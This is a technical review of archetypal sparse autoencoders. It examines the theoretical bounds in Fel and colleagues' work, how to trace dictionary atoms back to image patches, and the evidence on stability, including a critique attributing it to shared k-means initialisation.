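The proposition does not cover the relaxed version, because $\Lambda$ can move atoms out of the hull and reconstructions out of the cone. If the activations are centred and span the space, the cone is the whole space, so the result about reconstructions rules nothing out.

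Proposition E.3 bounds the rank of the dictionary by the rank of the activations. Fel and colleagues argue that this keeps the dictionary from becoming arbitrarily complex. The bound is correct when $\Lambda$ is zero, but it rarely rules out any dictionary. A dictionary with 768 columns has a rank of at most 768 anyway, so the bound restricts it further only if the activations span fewer than 768 dimensions. An ordinary SAE that has reached the least-squares solution also satisfies the bound, because its atoms are combinations of activations too.

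The two SAEs did differ greatly in *stable rank*, a measure of dimensionality that gives little weight to directions in which the atoms barely extend. For DINOv2, it was 5.9 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 141.6 for the TopK SAE. Both values are far below 768, so Proposition E.3 cannot explain the difference.

### The bound on stability

Proposition E.2 concerns two datasets of activations, $A$ and $A'$, that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and two archetypal dictionaries, $D = WA$ and $D' = W'A'$, with $k$ atoms each. It states that

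$$\|D - D'\|_F \le \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min(\|A\|_F, \|A'\|_F).$$

A stability result should guarantee a small distance between the dictionaries when the datasets are nearly the same. If the datasets are identical, $\varepsilon$ and the first term of the bound are zero, but the second term remains. Suppose the data are just (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each dictionary has one atom. One run could choose the first point and the other run the second. The atoms would then be perpendicular, but their distance of 1.41 would still be within the proposition's bound of 2.83.

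The gap grows with the dataset. For 250 million standardised DINOv2 activations, $\|A\|_F$ is about 438,000, so the bound allows corresponding atoms to be about 876,000 apart on average, even though a typical activation has length 28. The fact that both dictionaries lie in the hull is alone enough to give a much stronger bound, since no two atoms can be further apart than twice the length of the longest activation.

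The second term appears because the proof allows $W$ and $W'$ to be any two valid weight matrices. If both runs had the same weights, only $\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon$ would remain, and small changes in the data would have small effects on the dictionary. But each run learns its own weights. Proving stability would require showing that training leads to similar weights, or at least to weights that give similar atoms.

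Ordinary SAEs also have a simple bound, although Fel and colleagues see none comparable to theirs for the unconstrained case. They assume that the atoms of an ordinary SAE have length one, so two atoms are never more than 2 apart. Two ordinary dictionaries of $k$ atoms therefore satisfy $\|D - D'\|_F \le 2\sqrt{k}$, however much the data change. This bound is simpler than the one for the archetypal SAE and, for large datasets, much smaller, yet Fel and colleagues found ordinary SAEs to be the unstable ones.

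Brzozowski and Chung propose a different limit for the relaxed version. They write that $\delta$ bounds how far atoms can drift from the centroids, and that the distance between two runs is therefore at most $2\delta$. This bound holds only for the part of the distance that comes from $\Lambda$, because training also changes $W$, which can move an atom anywhere in the hull of the centroids.

### The bound on distance from the data

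The last proposition, E.4, concerns how far an atom is from real activations. Fel and colleagues measure this with an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. For a single atom, the score is one minus its cosine with the most similar activation, so an atom that points in the same direction as a real activation scores 0. The proposition states that the score of atom $j$ is at most

$$1 - \max_i w_{ji},$$

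or one minus its largest sample weight. The main text describes the score as "lower-bounded", but what they prove is an upper bound, which is what one would want for a distance.

The proof requires that all activations have length one and that the activations combined in an atom are mutually perpendicular. Then the dot product of the atom with one of these activations is that activation's weight. The atom's length is at most one, so the cosine between the atom and the activation is at least the weight.

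This assumption does not suit the method, because an atom for rabbit ears should combine patches with similar activations, and similar activations are not perpendicular. Fel and colleagues argue that a sparse $W$ keeps the assumption plausible by limiting how many activations overlap in an atom, but the training objective does not make $W$ sparse.

Even where the assumption holds, the bound is weak unless one activation has most of the weight. For 20 activations with equal weights, it allows a score of 0.95. At the start of training, every atom is the centroid of about 7,800 activations, so the bound is about 0.9999.

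One can get a better bound without assuming that the activations are perpendicular. For an atom $d = \sum_i w_i a_i$ whose activations have length one,

$$\|d\|^2 = \sum_i w_i\,(d \cdot a_i) \le \max_i\,(d \cdot a_i),$$

because a weighted average is never larger than its largest term. Dividing by $\|d\|$ shows that the atom's cosine with at least one of its activations is $\|d\|$ or more. The OOD score is therefore at most $1 - \|d\|$.

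If the 20 activations have a cosine of 0.9 with one another, the atom's length is 0.95 and its score is at most 0.05. If they are perpendicular, the length is 0.22 and the score can be as high as 0.78. An atom is therefore close to real activations if it combines patches that the network represents similarly. Being in the convex hull does not ensure that closeness, since the hull also contains averages of activations from unrelated patches.

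## How are the weights turned into images and places?

To see whether an atom combines similar patches or averages unrelated ones, a person has to look at the patches. Finding them takes five steps:

1. While recording the activations, store the image (or text) and the position that each row of $A$ comes from.
2. After training, take the atom's row of $W$ and sort the entries by size.
3. Look up the image and position for the largest entries.
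4. Mark the patch in the picture or the token in the text, with enough of the surroundings to make it recognisable.
5. State how much of the atom these entries account for.

The first step is to identify the image and position that each row of $A$ came from. With a 14 × 14 grid, each image fills 196 rows. Counting from zero, row 1,000,000 is position 8 of image 5,102, which is the ninth patch in the top row. If the rows are shuffled, as is common when training SAEs, this arithmetic no longer works and the match can't be reconstructed afterwards, so it is safer to store a label with each row. With four bytes for the image and one for the position, the labels for 250 million activations take up 1.25 gigabytes.

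Fel and colleagues ran k-means on augmented ImageNet pictures for their dictionary of 32,000 DINOv2 concepts. Augmentation often includes random crops and flips, and the label must then record them, or the trace will mark the wrong part of the photograph.

### How much each sample contributes

A weight does not take into account how long an activation is or where it points. For an atom $d = \sum_i w_i a_i$, one can define the contribution of sample $i$ as

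$$\frac{w_i\,(a_i \cdot d)}{\|d\|^2}.$$

This is the sample's share of the atom's length, measured along the atom's direction. The contributions sum to one because the $w_i a_i$ sum to $d$ and $d \cdot d = \|d\|^2$.

For example, let the atom be $d = 0.75\,(2, 0) + 0.25\,(0, 2) = (1.5, 0.5)$, so $\|d\|^2 = 2.5$. The dot products of the two samples with $d$ are 3 and 1, so their contributions are $0.75 \times 3 / 2.5 = 0.9$ and $0.25 \times 1 / 2.5 = 0.1$. The second sample has a quarter of the weight but supplies only a tenth of the atom, because the angle between the sample and $d$ is 72 degrees. Weights and contributions differ little when the samples resemble one another. In the invented "rabbit ear" trace, weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% become contributions of 38%, 30%, 20% and 11%.

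Unlike convex weights, contributions depend on the origin of the activation space. Suppose the average activation in the example is (1, 1) and we subtract it from both samples and from the atom. The weights are still 0.75 and 0.25, but the contributions are now 1.5 and −0.5. The second is negative because, relative to the average, that sample points away from the atom.

This matters for DINOv2, where Brzozowski and Chung measured a mean cosine of 0.298 between uncentred cluster averages. If all these averages had the same length, the overall mean would supply about 30% of an atom made from a single cluster and about 89% of an atom that mixes 20 typical clusters equally. Every sample gets credit for this shared part in proportion to its weight, whatever the picture shows. For broad atoms, uncentred contributions therefore add little information beyond the weights. Centring first shows how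 the atom differs from a typical activation, which is usually what a person wants to know.

The contributions of the displayed samples add up to the share of the atom that the list covers. The first sample alone covers 90% in the uncentred example and 150% after centring, so coverage alone can mislead. Coverage also doesn't measure anything the samples add at right angles to the atom. The angle between the atom and the weighted sum of the displayed samples is therefore useful too. For the first sample without centring, it is 18 degrees.

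### From centroids to patches

In an archetypal SAE, the entries of $W$ belong to centroids rather than patches. Each centroid is an average of activations, so $C = MA$, where row $j$ of $M$ contains one divided by the cluster's size for each member of cluster $j$ and zero for everything else. Substituting this gives

$$D = WC = (WM)A,$$

and the sample weights are the entries of $WM$. There is no need to store this matrix. The cluster number of each activation is enough, and at two bytes each these take up 500 megabytes.

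Suppose an atom gives a weight of 0.6 to a cluster of 6,000 patches and 0.4 to a cluster of 2,000. Each patch then has a sample weight of 0.0001 in the first cluster and 0.0002 in the second. A list sorted by sample weight would start with all 2,000 patches from the second cluster, although the first has more influence on the atom. Ranking the clusters and then showing some patches from each works better.

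All patches in a cluster have equal weight, so the weights can't determine which ones to show. Their contributions differ only through the dot product $a_i \cdot d$, so sorting by contribution selects the patches that match the atom best, and these may be unlike most of what went into it. Choosing the patches closest to the centroid also hides the cluster's variety. A random selection is less tidy but shows what the centroid averages over. If a program draws a cluster with probability proportional to its weight and then a random member of it, each patch's chance of appearing equals its sample weight.

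The trace identifies a cluster of patches, and the 20 shown are only examples. In an average cluster of about 7,800 patches, 20 patches account for about 0.26% of the weight. Using more centroids makes the clusters smaller. For the 32,000-concept dictionary, Fel and colleagues used 128,000 centroids and recorded 261 activations for each of 1.4 million images, or about 2,900 activations per centroid.

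### The part without a trace

No sample weights account for the learned shift that the relaxed archetypal SAE adds to each atom. If $\lambda$ is the row of $\Lambda$ for atom $d$, the share of the atom that comes from the shift is

$$\frac{\lambda \cdot d}{\|d\|^2},$$

and this share and the contributions of the samples add up to one.

A shift can matter even when its share is tiny. The shift of (0.12, −0.58) that removed the reconstruction error for one of the rabbit ears turned the atom by 7 degrees, but its share is 0.1% because it is almost perpendicular to the finished atom. A trace should therefore also report the angle between the finished atom and the part built from centroids.

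### Positions in convolutional networks

A label such as "row 3, column 9" refers to a position in a grid of activations, which is much coarser than the picture. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applies NMF to the activations from all positions in a set of images, rearranges each concept's codes into one grid per image, and enlarges each grid to the size of the picture by interpolation. An atom's sample weights, like these codes, have one entry per row of $A$, so they can be rearranged and enlarged into heat maps in the same way.

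The enlarged maps were blobs that did not line up well with the objects. Collins and colleagues scored them against hand-drawn outlines by dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. The score was 65% for a set of elephant photographs and 57% for pyramids. A post-processing step that adjusts each map using the picture raised these scores to 76% and 70%.

In a convolutional network, an activation depends on the pixels in its *receptive field*, which a sharper outline does not show. Two 3 × 3 filters in a row give a receptive field of 5 × 5 pixels, and each step that halves the grid doubles how much later filters widen it. In the last convolutional layer of VGG19, which Collins and colleagues used for these photographs, the receptive field is 252 pixels wide. In a picture 224 pixels wide, one grid cell covers a width of 16 pixels, but an activation near the centre can depend on every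 pixel. Pixels in the middle of the receptive field usually matter most, because more paths through the layers connect them to the activation. Still, a trace that marks only the grid cell may leave out some of what the activation responded to.

One check is to cover parts of the picture, run the network again and see which covered parts lower the activation's dot product with the atom. Another is to use a network that allows an exact calculation. The layers in *FaCT* (2025) make each concept's code a weighted sum of the input pixels, with weights that change from picture to picture. In such a network, one could also divide a sample's contribution among its pixels, because the contribution is proportional to $a_i \cdot d$ and the activation is a weighted sum of pixels. Most networks lack such layers, so this doesn't work for them.

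### Mixing between tokens in transformers

In a vision transformer, attention lets each patch take in information from any other patch, even in the first layer, so the receptive field does not grow layer by layer. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that patch activations still stayed local even in deep layers, but that the last layer spread information across all tokens until every patch contained the same information. A trace from such a layer can lead to the right image but the wrong place in it. Not all transformers lose location this way, since Fel and colleagues found DINOv2 concepts that closely follow the outlines of objects.

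Some patches are unreliable even in networks that mostly preserve location. Large transformers produce a few patch activations that are far longer than the rest, mainly in uniform areas such as backgrounds. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) summarises evidence that these activations do poorly when used to predict the patch's position or reconstruct its pixels. However, they represent the whole image well. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), a classifier given one patch activation per image was much more accurate with a long one than with an ordinary one.

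A trace may therefore include a patch of empty sky because of a rabbit at the other end of the photograph. Long activations also tend to contribute more than one would expect from their weights. Printing each activation's length next to its patch would help a person spot them.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* proposes, as a remedy, giving the network extra tokens, called registers, where it can keep information about the whole picture. The DINOv2 model with 261 activations per image has five extra tokens, four of which are registers. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of concepts from that model that were active only on registers, including lighting, motion blur and artistic style. For these concepts, a trace can identify the picture but not a place in it, so the display should mark the whole picture instead of an arbitrary patch.

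Fel and colleagues also found concepts that are active almost everywhere except on the object. For ImageNet's "rabbit" class, one of the three most important concepts is active on the patches around the rabbit but disappears if someone removes the rabbit. A map of the active patches highlights the surroundings, where the network stores the information. A map of the regions that switch the concept off when covered highlights the rabbit, where the information comes from. Sample weights correspond to the first map, so a trace for this concept would probably consist of grass and hutch walls.

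Other concepts in the same dictionary represent a position in the picture, such as the left side or the bottom. Their patches may have nothing visible in common, so plotting the grid positions of all the traced patches would reveal such a concept much faster than looking at the patches.

Tokens in a language model raise the same problem. In models that generate text from left to right, an activation can depend on any earlier token but not on later ones. If a trace leads to the word "it", the activation there may depend on a rabbit mentioned two sentences earlier, so it makes sense to show the text before the token.

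### The trace and the strongest examples

The more common gallery of inputs that activate a concept most needs no sample weights, so it works for any concept vector. An input can top that gallery and be missing from the trace, like the close-up in the invented "rabbit ear" example. The two lists can also differ for other reasons:

- A sample can have a large weight without resembling the atom. The sample (0, 2) has a quarter of the weight in the atom (1.5, 0.5), but its dot product with the atom is only a third of the other sample's.
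- Long activations have large dot products even if their direction matches only roughly.
- In an SAE, the encoder calculates the codes with its own matrix, so the largest codes need not belong to the activations with the largest dot products. A TopK encoder also sets a concept's code to zero if enough other concepts score higher on the same patch.

There is good evidence that the strongest activations are the most reliable signs of a concept. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token by its dot product with a concept vector, then compared the scores of tokens inside and outside regions that people had labelled with the concept. The scores overlapped heavily. In a dataset of labelled surfaces, an average of only about 40% of the tokens inside the regions scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from pictures without the concept, even at the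 best layer.

Goldberg and colleagues then predicted that a concept was present if at least one token scored above a threshold. They measured the results with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this rule reached 0.83 with vectors from linear classifiers in a Llama model that takes images and text. Averaging the scores of all tokens gave 0.67, and asking the model directly whether the concept was present gave 0.69. For most concepts, only the top 5–10% of tokens inside the labelled regions scored above the best threshold, and lowering it added more noise than signal.

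Attention is the proposed explanation for the pattern. If part of a layer both detects a concept and adds more of it to the tokens, gaps between tokens that already score high can grow faster than gaps between the rest. In SAEs, the choice of threshold made little difference, probably because training already pushes most codes to zero.

These results favour using the strongest examples to show what a concept looks like at its clearest. A trace through centroids gives equal weight to every member of a cluster, including patches where a person would hardly notice the concept. But those patches are part of the vector, and a gallery of the strongest examples leaves them out. For example, if an "ear" atom draws a third of its weight from a cluster of dry leaves, the gallery may still show only ears.

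### Tests against known locations

Researchers have tested concept locations against human labels, but they used codes and dot products rather than sample weights. Collins and colleagues computed their overlap scores for maps of codes. To test the archetypal SAE, Fel and colleagues made collages of four known objects each and checked whether some code exceeded a threshold whenever a given object was present. They pooled each collage's activations into a single vector, so even sample weights from this experiment could not identify a place within a collage.

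Goldberg and colleagues came closest to testing a trace. For each picture, they averaged the activations of its highest-scoring tokens, which gives a convex combination with equal weights and known positions. They then used nine existing methods to map which parts of the picture made its activations similar to this average, and did the same for the general concept vector. On COCO, the maps for the average matched the labelled regions at least as well as the maps for the general vector with all nine methods. This suggests that a vector built from a few well-chosen places in one picture can help locate a concept there. The test never used the general vector's sample weights, so it does not show whether the samples behind that vector lie in the right places.

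If the patch activations stayed separate, one could test the traces directly on the collages by adding up the sample weight that an atom for a certain gem gives to patches showing that gem. If the four objects fill equal areas, choosing patches at random from collages containing that gem would already give 25%, so a useful trace would have to score well above that.

None of these three studies showed traces to people. Researchers could show one group the trace and another the strongest examples, then compare how well each group predicts which new pictures will activate the concept.

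## Does keeping concepts inside the data make them more stable or more accurate?

A trace explains one atom from one training run. If a second run on the same activations gives a different dictionary, the trace may describe an atom that does not recur. This often happens with ordinary SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs differing only in their random starting values can share as few as 30% of their atoms, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Fel and colleagues designed the archetypal SAE mainly to solve this problem. Their Proposition E.2 is too loose to guarantee stability, so the evidence for its stability comes from experiments.

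### The stability score

The order of the atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their atoms first. Fel and colleagues scale all atoms to length one and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} d_j \cdot d'_{\pi(j)},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one. For example, if one run finds the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another finds (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the best pairing has cosines of 1 and 0.8, and the score is 0.9. Two sets of 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.1.

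The paper's formula also counts two atoms as a match if they point in opposite directions. This is lenient, because an SAE's codes are never negative and opposite atoms can represent opposite concepts. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one such pair for white and black shirts.

Very different changes can also produce the same average score. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret a score of 0.54 to mean that about half the atoms recur exactly and the rest are new. But the score could be the same if every atom had turned by 57 degrees.

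### Results on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same data with different random seeds. The table shows their results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms, along with the average out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which is lower when the atoms point in nearly the same directions as real activations.

| Method | Must atoms lie in the hull? | Stability | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
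| SAE with an L1 penalty | no | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | no | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | no | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | no | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | yes | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | in it or near it | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The archetypal SAE's atoms are much closer to real activations than the TopK SAE's. Its OOD score of 0.060 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees between an atom and the nearest activation, compared with 63 degrees for the TopK SAE. Convex NMF, which has the same constraint, also does well on this measure.

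It is less clear that the constraint causes the stability. Semi-NMF is about as stable as the two constrained methods, even though its atoms can lie anywhere and many of them are far from the data.

### The shared start

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the archetypal SAE's stability comes from its starting point. They distinguish *stability*, where two runs agree at the end, from *stabilisation*, where runs with different starting points move towards the same solution. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

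Fel and colleagues varied the order of the training batches and the encoder's starting values between runs. But all archetypal runs started from the same centroids, so an archetypal SAE that learned nothing would have had a perfect stability score. The ordinary SAEs started from different random dictionaries. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the archetypal constraint from the effect of the shared starting point.

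To separate them, Brzozowski and Chung first gave the archetypal SAE random starts. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms on activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160m and tracked the distance between two runs over 50 million tokens. They measured distance as one minus the cosine between an atom and the nearest atom in the other dictionary, averaged over all atoms. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, the distance fell to about 0.17. For archetypal SAEs with random weights and shifts, it fell from about 0.88 to about 0.35, even though both runs used the same centroids.

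The archetypal constraint clearly did not improve convergence, but Brzozowski and Chung seem to overstate the difference when they say that the archetypal runs converged at roughly half the rate of the ordinary ones. Random dictionaries of this size start about 0.87 apart, so the ordinary runs closed about 80% of the gap and the archetypal runs about 60%.

The random weights may also have been a poor starting point. If they were spread over all 4,096 centroids, every atom started near the centroids' average, which is close to zero for centred activations. A fairer test would repeat k-means with a new seed for each run, so that the dictionaries start from different but equally sensible centroids.

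When archetypal runs began from the usual shared start, the distance between them stayed at zero throughout. The simplest explanation is that the atoms hardly moved. In that case, each atom would still trace mostly to the cluster where it started, and training would have added little to k-means.

### An ordinary SAE with the same start

Brzozowski and Chung also tested the reverse by starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the shared centroids. They used the public example notebook for the archetypal SAE, which analyses DINOv2 patches from pictures of rabbits, and repeated the experiment on Pythia-160m with Wikipedia text. The table shows the distance between two runs, which is one minus the average cosine of their atoms, this time paired one-to-one.

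| SAE | Start of the dictionary | DINOv2 | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK | shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The first two rows reproduce the original finding that the archetypal SAE is more stable than an ordinary SAE with a random start. But the ordinary SAE is the most stable of all when it has the same start. Its distance of 0.068 on DINOv2 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.932, which is almost the same as the 0.927 that Fel and colleagues report for the archetypal SAE. The two experiments differ in many ways, however.

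Brzozowski and Chung also switched off the constraint inside the archetypal SAE and got exactly the same numbers as in the last row. They explain that the archetypal SAE without its constraint is an ordinary SAE that starts from the centroids, so the match is not independent confirmation.

They suggest that k-means puts the atoms in dense regions of the data, so the atoms move less during training and the order of the batches matters less. Any dictionary scores higher on this measure if it stays where it started, so the result doesn't make the ordinary SAE with a shared start a better method. A shared start does make a result repeatable, but so does fixing the random seed of an ordinary SAE.

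The experiments are small. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that they used one class of images, one layer of one language model and one set of training settings, and that longer training could change how the methods rank. They also leave open whether the constraint has benefits other than stability. Fel and colleagues, who trained on all of ImageNet, do not appear to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison at that scale.

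### Cosines and the average activation

Brzozowski and Chung also object that cosines between atoms can be high just because the atoms all contain the average activation. Suppose the average is (3, 0, 0) and two atoms are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.9, although they share only the average. After subtracting it, the cosine is 0. They compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars all appear in nearly the same direction from Earth even though they are far apart.

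Archetypal dictionaries are especially prone to this problem, because every convex combination of uncentred activations contains some version of the average activation. Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in their experiments, and their argument about the shared start doesn't depend on this objection.

Fel and colleagues may not have centred the activations for their published scores, but the stable rank gives a rough check on how much a shared average could matter. If all atoms have length one, the average cosine between two atoms of a dictionary is at most about one divided by its stable rank. The relaxed archetypal SAE on DINOv2 had a stable rank of 5.9, so the limit is 0.17. If Fel and colleagues computed that stable rank from atoms of length one, a shared average can account for only a small part of the score of 0.927. The shared start is a more serious problem than the shared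 average.

Brzozowski and Chung also object to standardising the activations, at least for language models. Standardisation divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the result depends on a coordinate system they consider arbitrary. Subtracting the average is enough to make the cosines meaningful.

### When different dictionaries are equally good

Instability may not mean that a dictionary is wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many concepts form curves or surfaces instead of single directions. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changes the model's predictions smoothly.

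An SAE can cover such a circle with several atoms, each of which responds to one part of it. Suppose one run spaces four atoms evenly around the circle, and another run places its four atoms halfway between those positions. The two dictionaries describe the circle equally well, but each atom is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so the stability score is only 0.71. If this is common, a shared start leads the runs to the same one of many equally good divisions, and the sample weights describe where that division happens to fall. Bhalla and colleagues, whose paper came out two months before Brzozowski and Chung's critique, recommend looking for groups of atoms that belong together.

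Agreement between runs with different starting points seems informative. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs trained on GPT-2, an older language model, had a large set of stable atoms and a smaller unstable set. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the stable share collapsed. Automatically generated descriptions could sound plausible even for atoms that did not recur, so a convincing description cannot replace checking whether an atom recurs across runs.

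A high cosine similarity also doesn't show that two atoms do the same thing in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test of their effect on the output. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Agreement with a classifier

Fel and colleagues tested whether a dictionary contains directions that the network uses by comparing its atoms with the class vectors in a classifier's output layer. For each class, they took the highest cosine between the class vector and any atom. The *plausibility* score is the average of these cosines over all classes. The table shows the smallest and largest dictionaries they tested. The last column is for the largest relaxation they tried, $\delta = 1$.

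| Network | Atoms | TopK SAE | Archetypal SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50 | 512 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ResNet50 | 32,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 512 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| ViT | 32,000 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The archetypal SAE without relaxation always beat the TopK SAE, often by a wide margin. The relaxed version did worse than the TopK SAE on ConvNeXt when the dictionary was small. On the same network, the TopK SAE did not improve with 60 times as many atoms.

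This score compares atoms with class vectors instead of with another run, so a shared starting point cannot inflate it directly. The k-means centroids could still account for much of the gain. If a cluster contains mostly patches from one class, its average probably points in nearly the same direction as that class's vector. An archetypal SAE with 32,000 atoms starts with every such average in its dictionary. Measuring what the constraint adds would require scores for the centroids themselves and for a TopK SAE that starts from them, but Fel and colleagues report neither.

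A high score is also little evidence that a dictionary captures finer concepts, since a dictionary with one atom per class could score perfectly without containing anything like "rabbit ear". Fel and colleagues give examples of finer concepts from DINOv2, where the relaxed archetypal SAE had separate atoms for rabbits' ears, faces, bodies and paws, while the TopK SAE's rabbit atoms were less clearly divided. Another atom was active on barbers but not on their customers. These examples are suggestive, but Fel and colleagues selected them and did not ask people to compare the dictionaries without knowing which was which.

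### Known objects in collages

The other benchmark measures whether a dictionary can recover objects that the experimenters put into the images. Fel and colleagues used an image generator to make twelve sets of objects, such as gems, birds and playing cards, with 9 to 20 objects per set. For each set they made 4,000 collages of four objects, half for training and half for testing. They gave each method exactly as many atoms as there were objects. The accuracy for object $j$ is

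$$\max_{i,\,\lambda} \; P\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big),$$

where $y_j$ records whether the object is in the collage, $z_i$ is the code for atom $i$ and $\lambda$ is a threshold. In other words, it is the share of collages for which the best atom, with the best threshold, correctly indicates whether the object is there. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
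|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| k-means | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| TopK SAE | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The relaxed version was slightly less accurate than the strict one on all four networks.

Most of these accuracies are less impressive than they look, because each collage contains only four objects. Always answering "absent" would be correct 56% of the time in a set of 9 objects and 80% in a set of 20. Convex NMF's accuracy of 0.76 is within this range, so the method may have learned very little, and an ordinary SAE's accuracy is not much higher. This makes the archetypal SAE's advantage more striking.

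The hull constraint cannot be the whole explanation, because convex NMF obeys it too. One can also work out what the constraint allows. Suppose the activation of a collage is the average of its four objects' activations. No mixture of collages is then a pure ruby, since at most a quarter of any collage is ruby. But with $c$ objects that appear equally often, the average of all collages that contain a ruby, minus the average of all collages, is

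$$\frac{c - 4}{4(c - 1)}\,(r - m),$$

where $r$ is the ruby's activation and $m$ is the average over all objects. With centred activations, this convex combination points exactly towards what distinguishes a ruby from the other objects. Convex NMF is free to find the same vector, so its failure probably lies in how Fel and colleagues trained it or in how it computes its codes.

The archetypal SAE has an encoder like an ordinary SAE's and starts from k-means centroids, so the natural comparison is again an ordinary SAE with the same starting point. If that SAE also reached 0.95, the starting point would explain the improvement. If it stayed near 0.81, that would be good evidence that the constraint helps when combined with an SAE's encoder. Until someone runs this test, the benchmark shows only that the archetypal SAE as a whole works well on collages when the number of concepts is known in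 advance.

### Related concepts that merge

The constraint could also make a dictionary less accurate. *Feature absorption* occurs when an SAE represents several related concepts, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", with one atom for the family. *HiPACE* models it as a choice between two ways of representing a sample. Suppose that each fruit is a shared "fruit" direction plus a distinctive part of length $\alpha$, that all these parts are perpendicular, and that the sample contains $k$ fruits. The SAE's loss is the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every atom it uses.

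With one atom per fruit, there is no error and the cost is $\lambda k$. With only a fruit atom, the cost is $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$, because the distinctive parts are missing. The single atom is cheaper if

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

For archetypal SAEs, *HiPACE* assumes that each fruit's atom contains a little of the other fruits, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k \cdot k/K$ for a family of $K$ fruits. The threshold then falls to

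$$\frac{\alpha^2 k\,(1 - k/K)}{k - 1}.$$

For $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and five fruits present, it falls from 0.31 to 0.16 in a family of 10, but only to 0.30 in a family of 100. If the assumption is right, archetypal SAEs merge small families more easily than ordinary SAEs do.

The assumption does not fit the model it is based on. In that model, each fruit appears independently of the others, with a probability of 0.3 in the simulations. In a family of 10 fruits, about 1.2% of the activations therefore contain an apple and no other fruit. These activations are pure "apple" vectors inside the hull, so an archetypal atom can represent an apple alone. *HiPACE* reports that its simulations confirm the lower threshold, but the choice of centroids or the training could be the cause instead of the hull. The assumption is more reasonable for concepts that never occur alone, such as a rabbit's ear, which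 always appears with fur.

Evidence from real networks is limited. *HiPACE* reports that an archetypal SAE "collapses" on Pythia-160m, meaning that for every family of words it tested, the same atom had the largest code for every member. Absorption could explain this, but so could a single atom that responds strongly to the average activation, which would produce the same result even for groups of unrelated words. The same measure had also failed a preregistered test on ordinary SAEs, where its correlation with the predicted threshold was +0.41 instead of −0.6 or lower. The paper's main results on real networks use a different measure and only TopK SAEs.

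### Whether convex mixtures suit DINOv2

A method should be better at finding the right concepts if its constraint matches how the network organises its activations. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel and colleagues, suggests that DINOv2's activations are sums of several convex mixtures, an idea it calls the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*. For a given image patch, one mixture might represent the animal (mostly rabbit), another the colour (mostly brown), and another the depth in the scene. Each mixture has its own group of archetypes, and only a few groups are active in any one patch.

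The theoretical argument for the hypothesis starts from attention. Each attention head in a transformer computes a weighted average of vectors from the patches of an image. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the head's output is a convex combination of these vectors, and the layer adds the outputs of all its heads. But the hypothesis requires archetypes that stay the same across images, and these vectors come from the image that the network is processing, so the corners of their convex hull change from one image to the next. The full activation also includes the output of other parts of the network, which do not form averages.

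Fel and colleagues present three observations from DINOv2's last layer as "compatible evidence, not proof":

- *Paths between patches.* A straight line between two activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path that hops between neighbouring activations stays close to it. The path stays close partly by construction, because it consists of short steps between real activations. The result for the straight line is awkward for the hypothesis, because a sum of convex sets is itself convex and should contain the line. The two fit together only if different patches use different groups of archetypes.
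- *Reconstruction from few archetypes.* With only about 10 archetypes per image, archetypal analysis had a lower error than an SAE, even though its codes have to add up to one. But each image had its own archetypes, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues also found that a few principal components capture most of the variation within an image. The result may therefore show only that the patches of one image vary in few ways.
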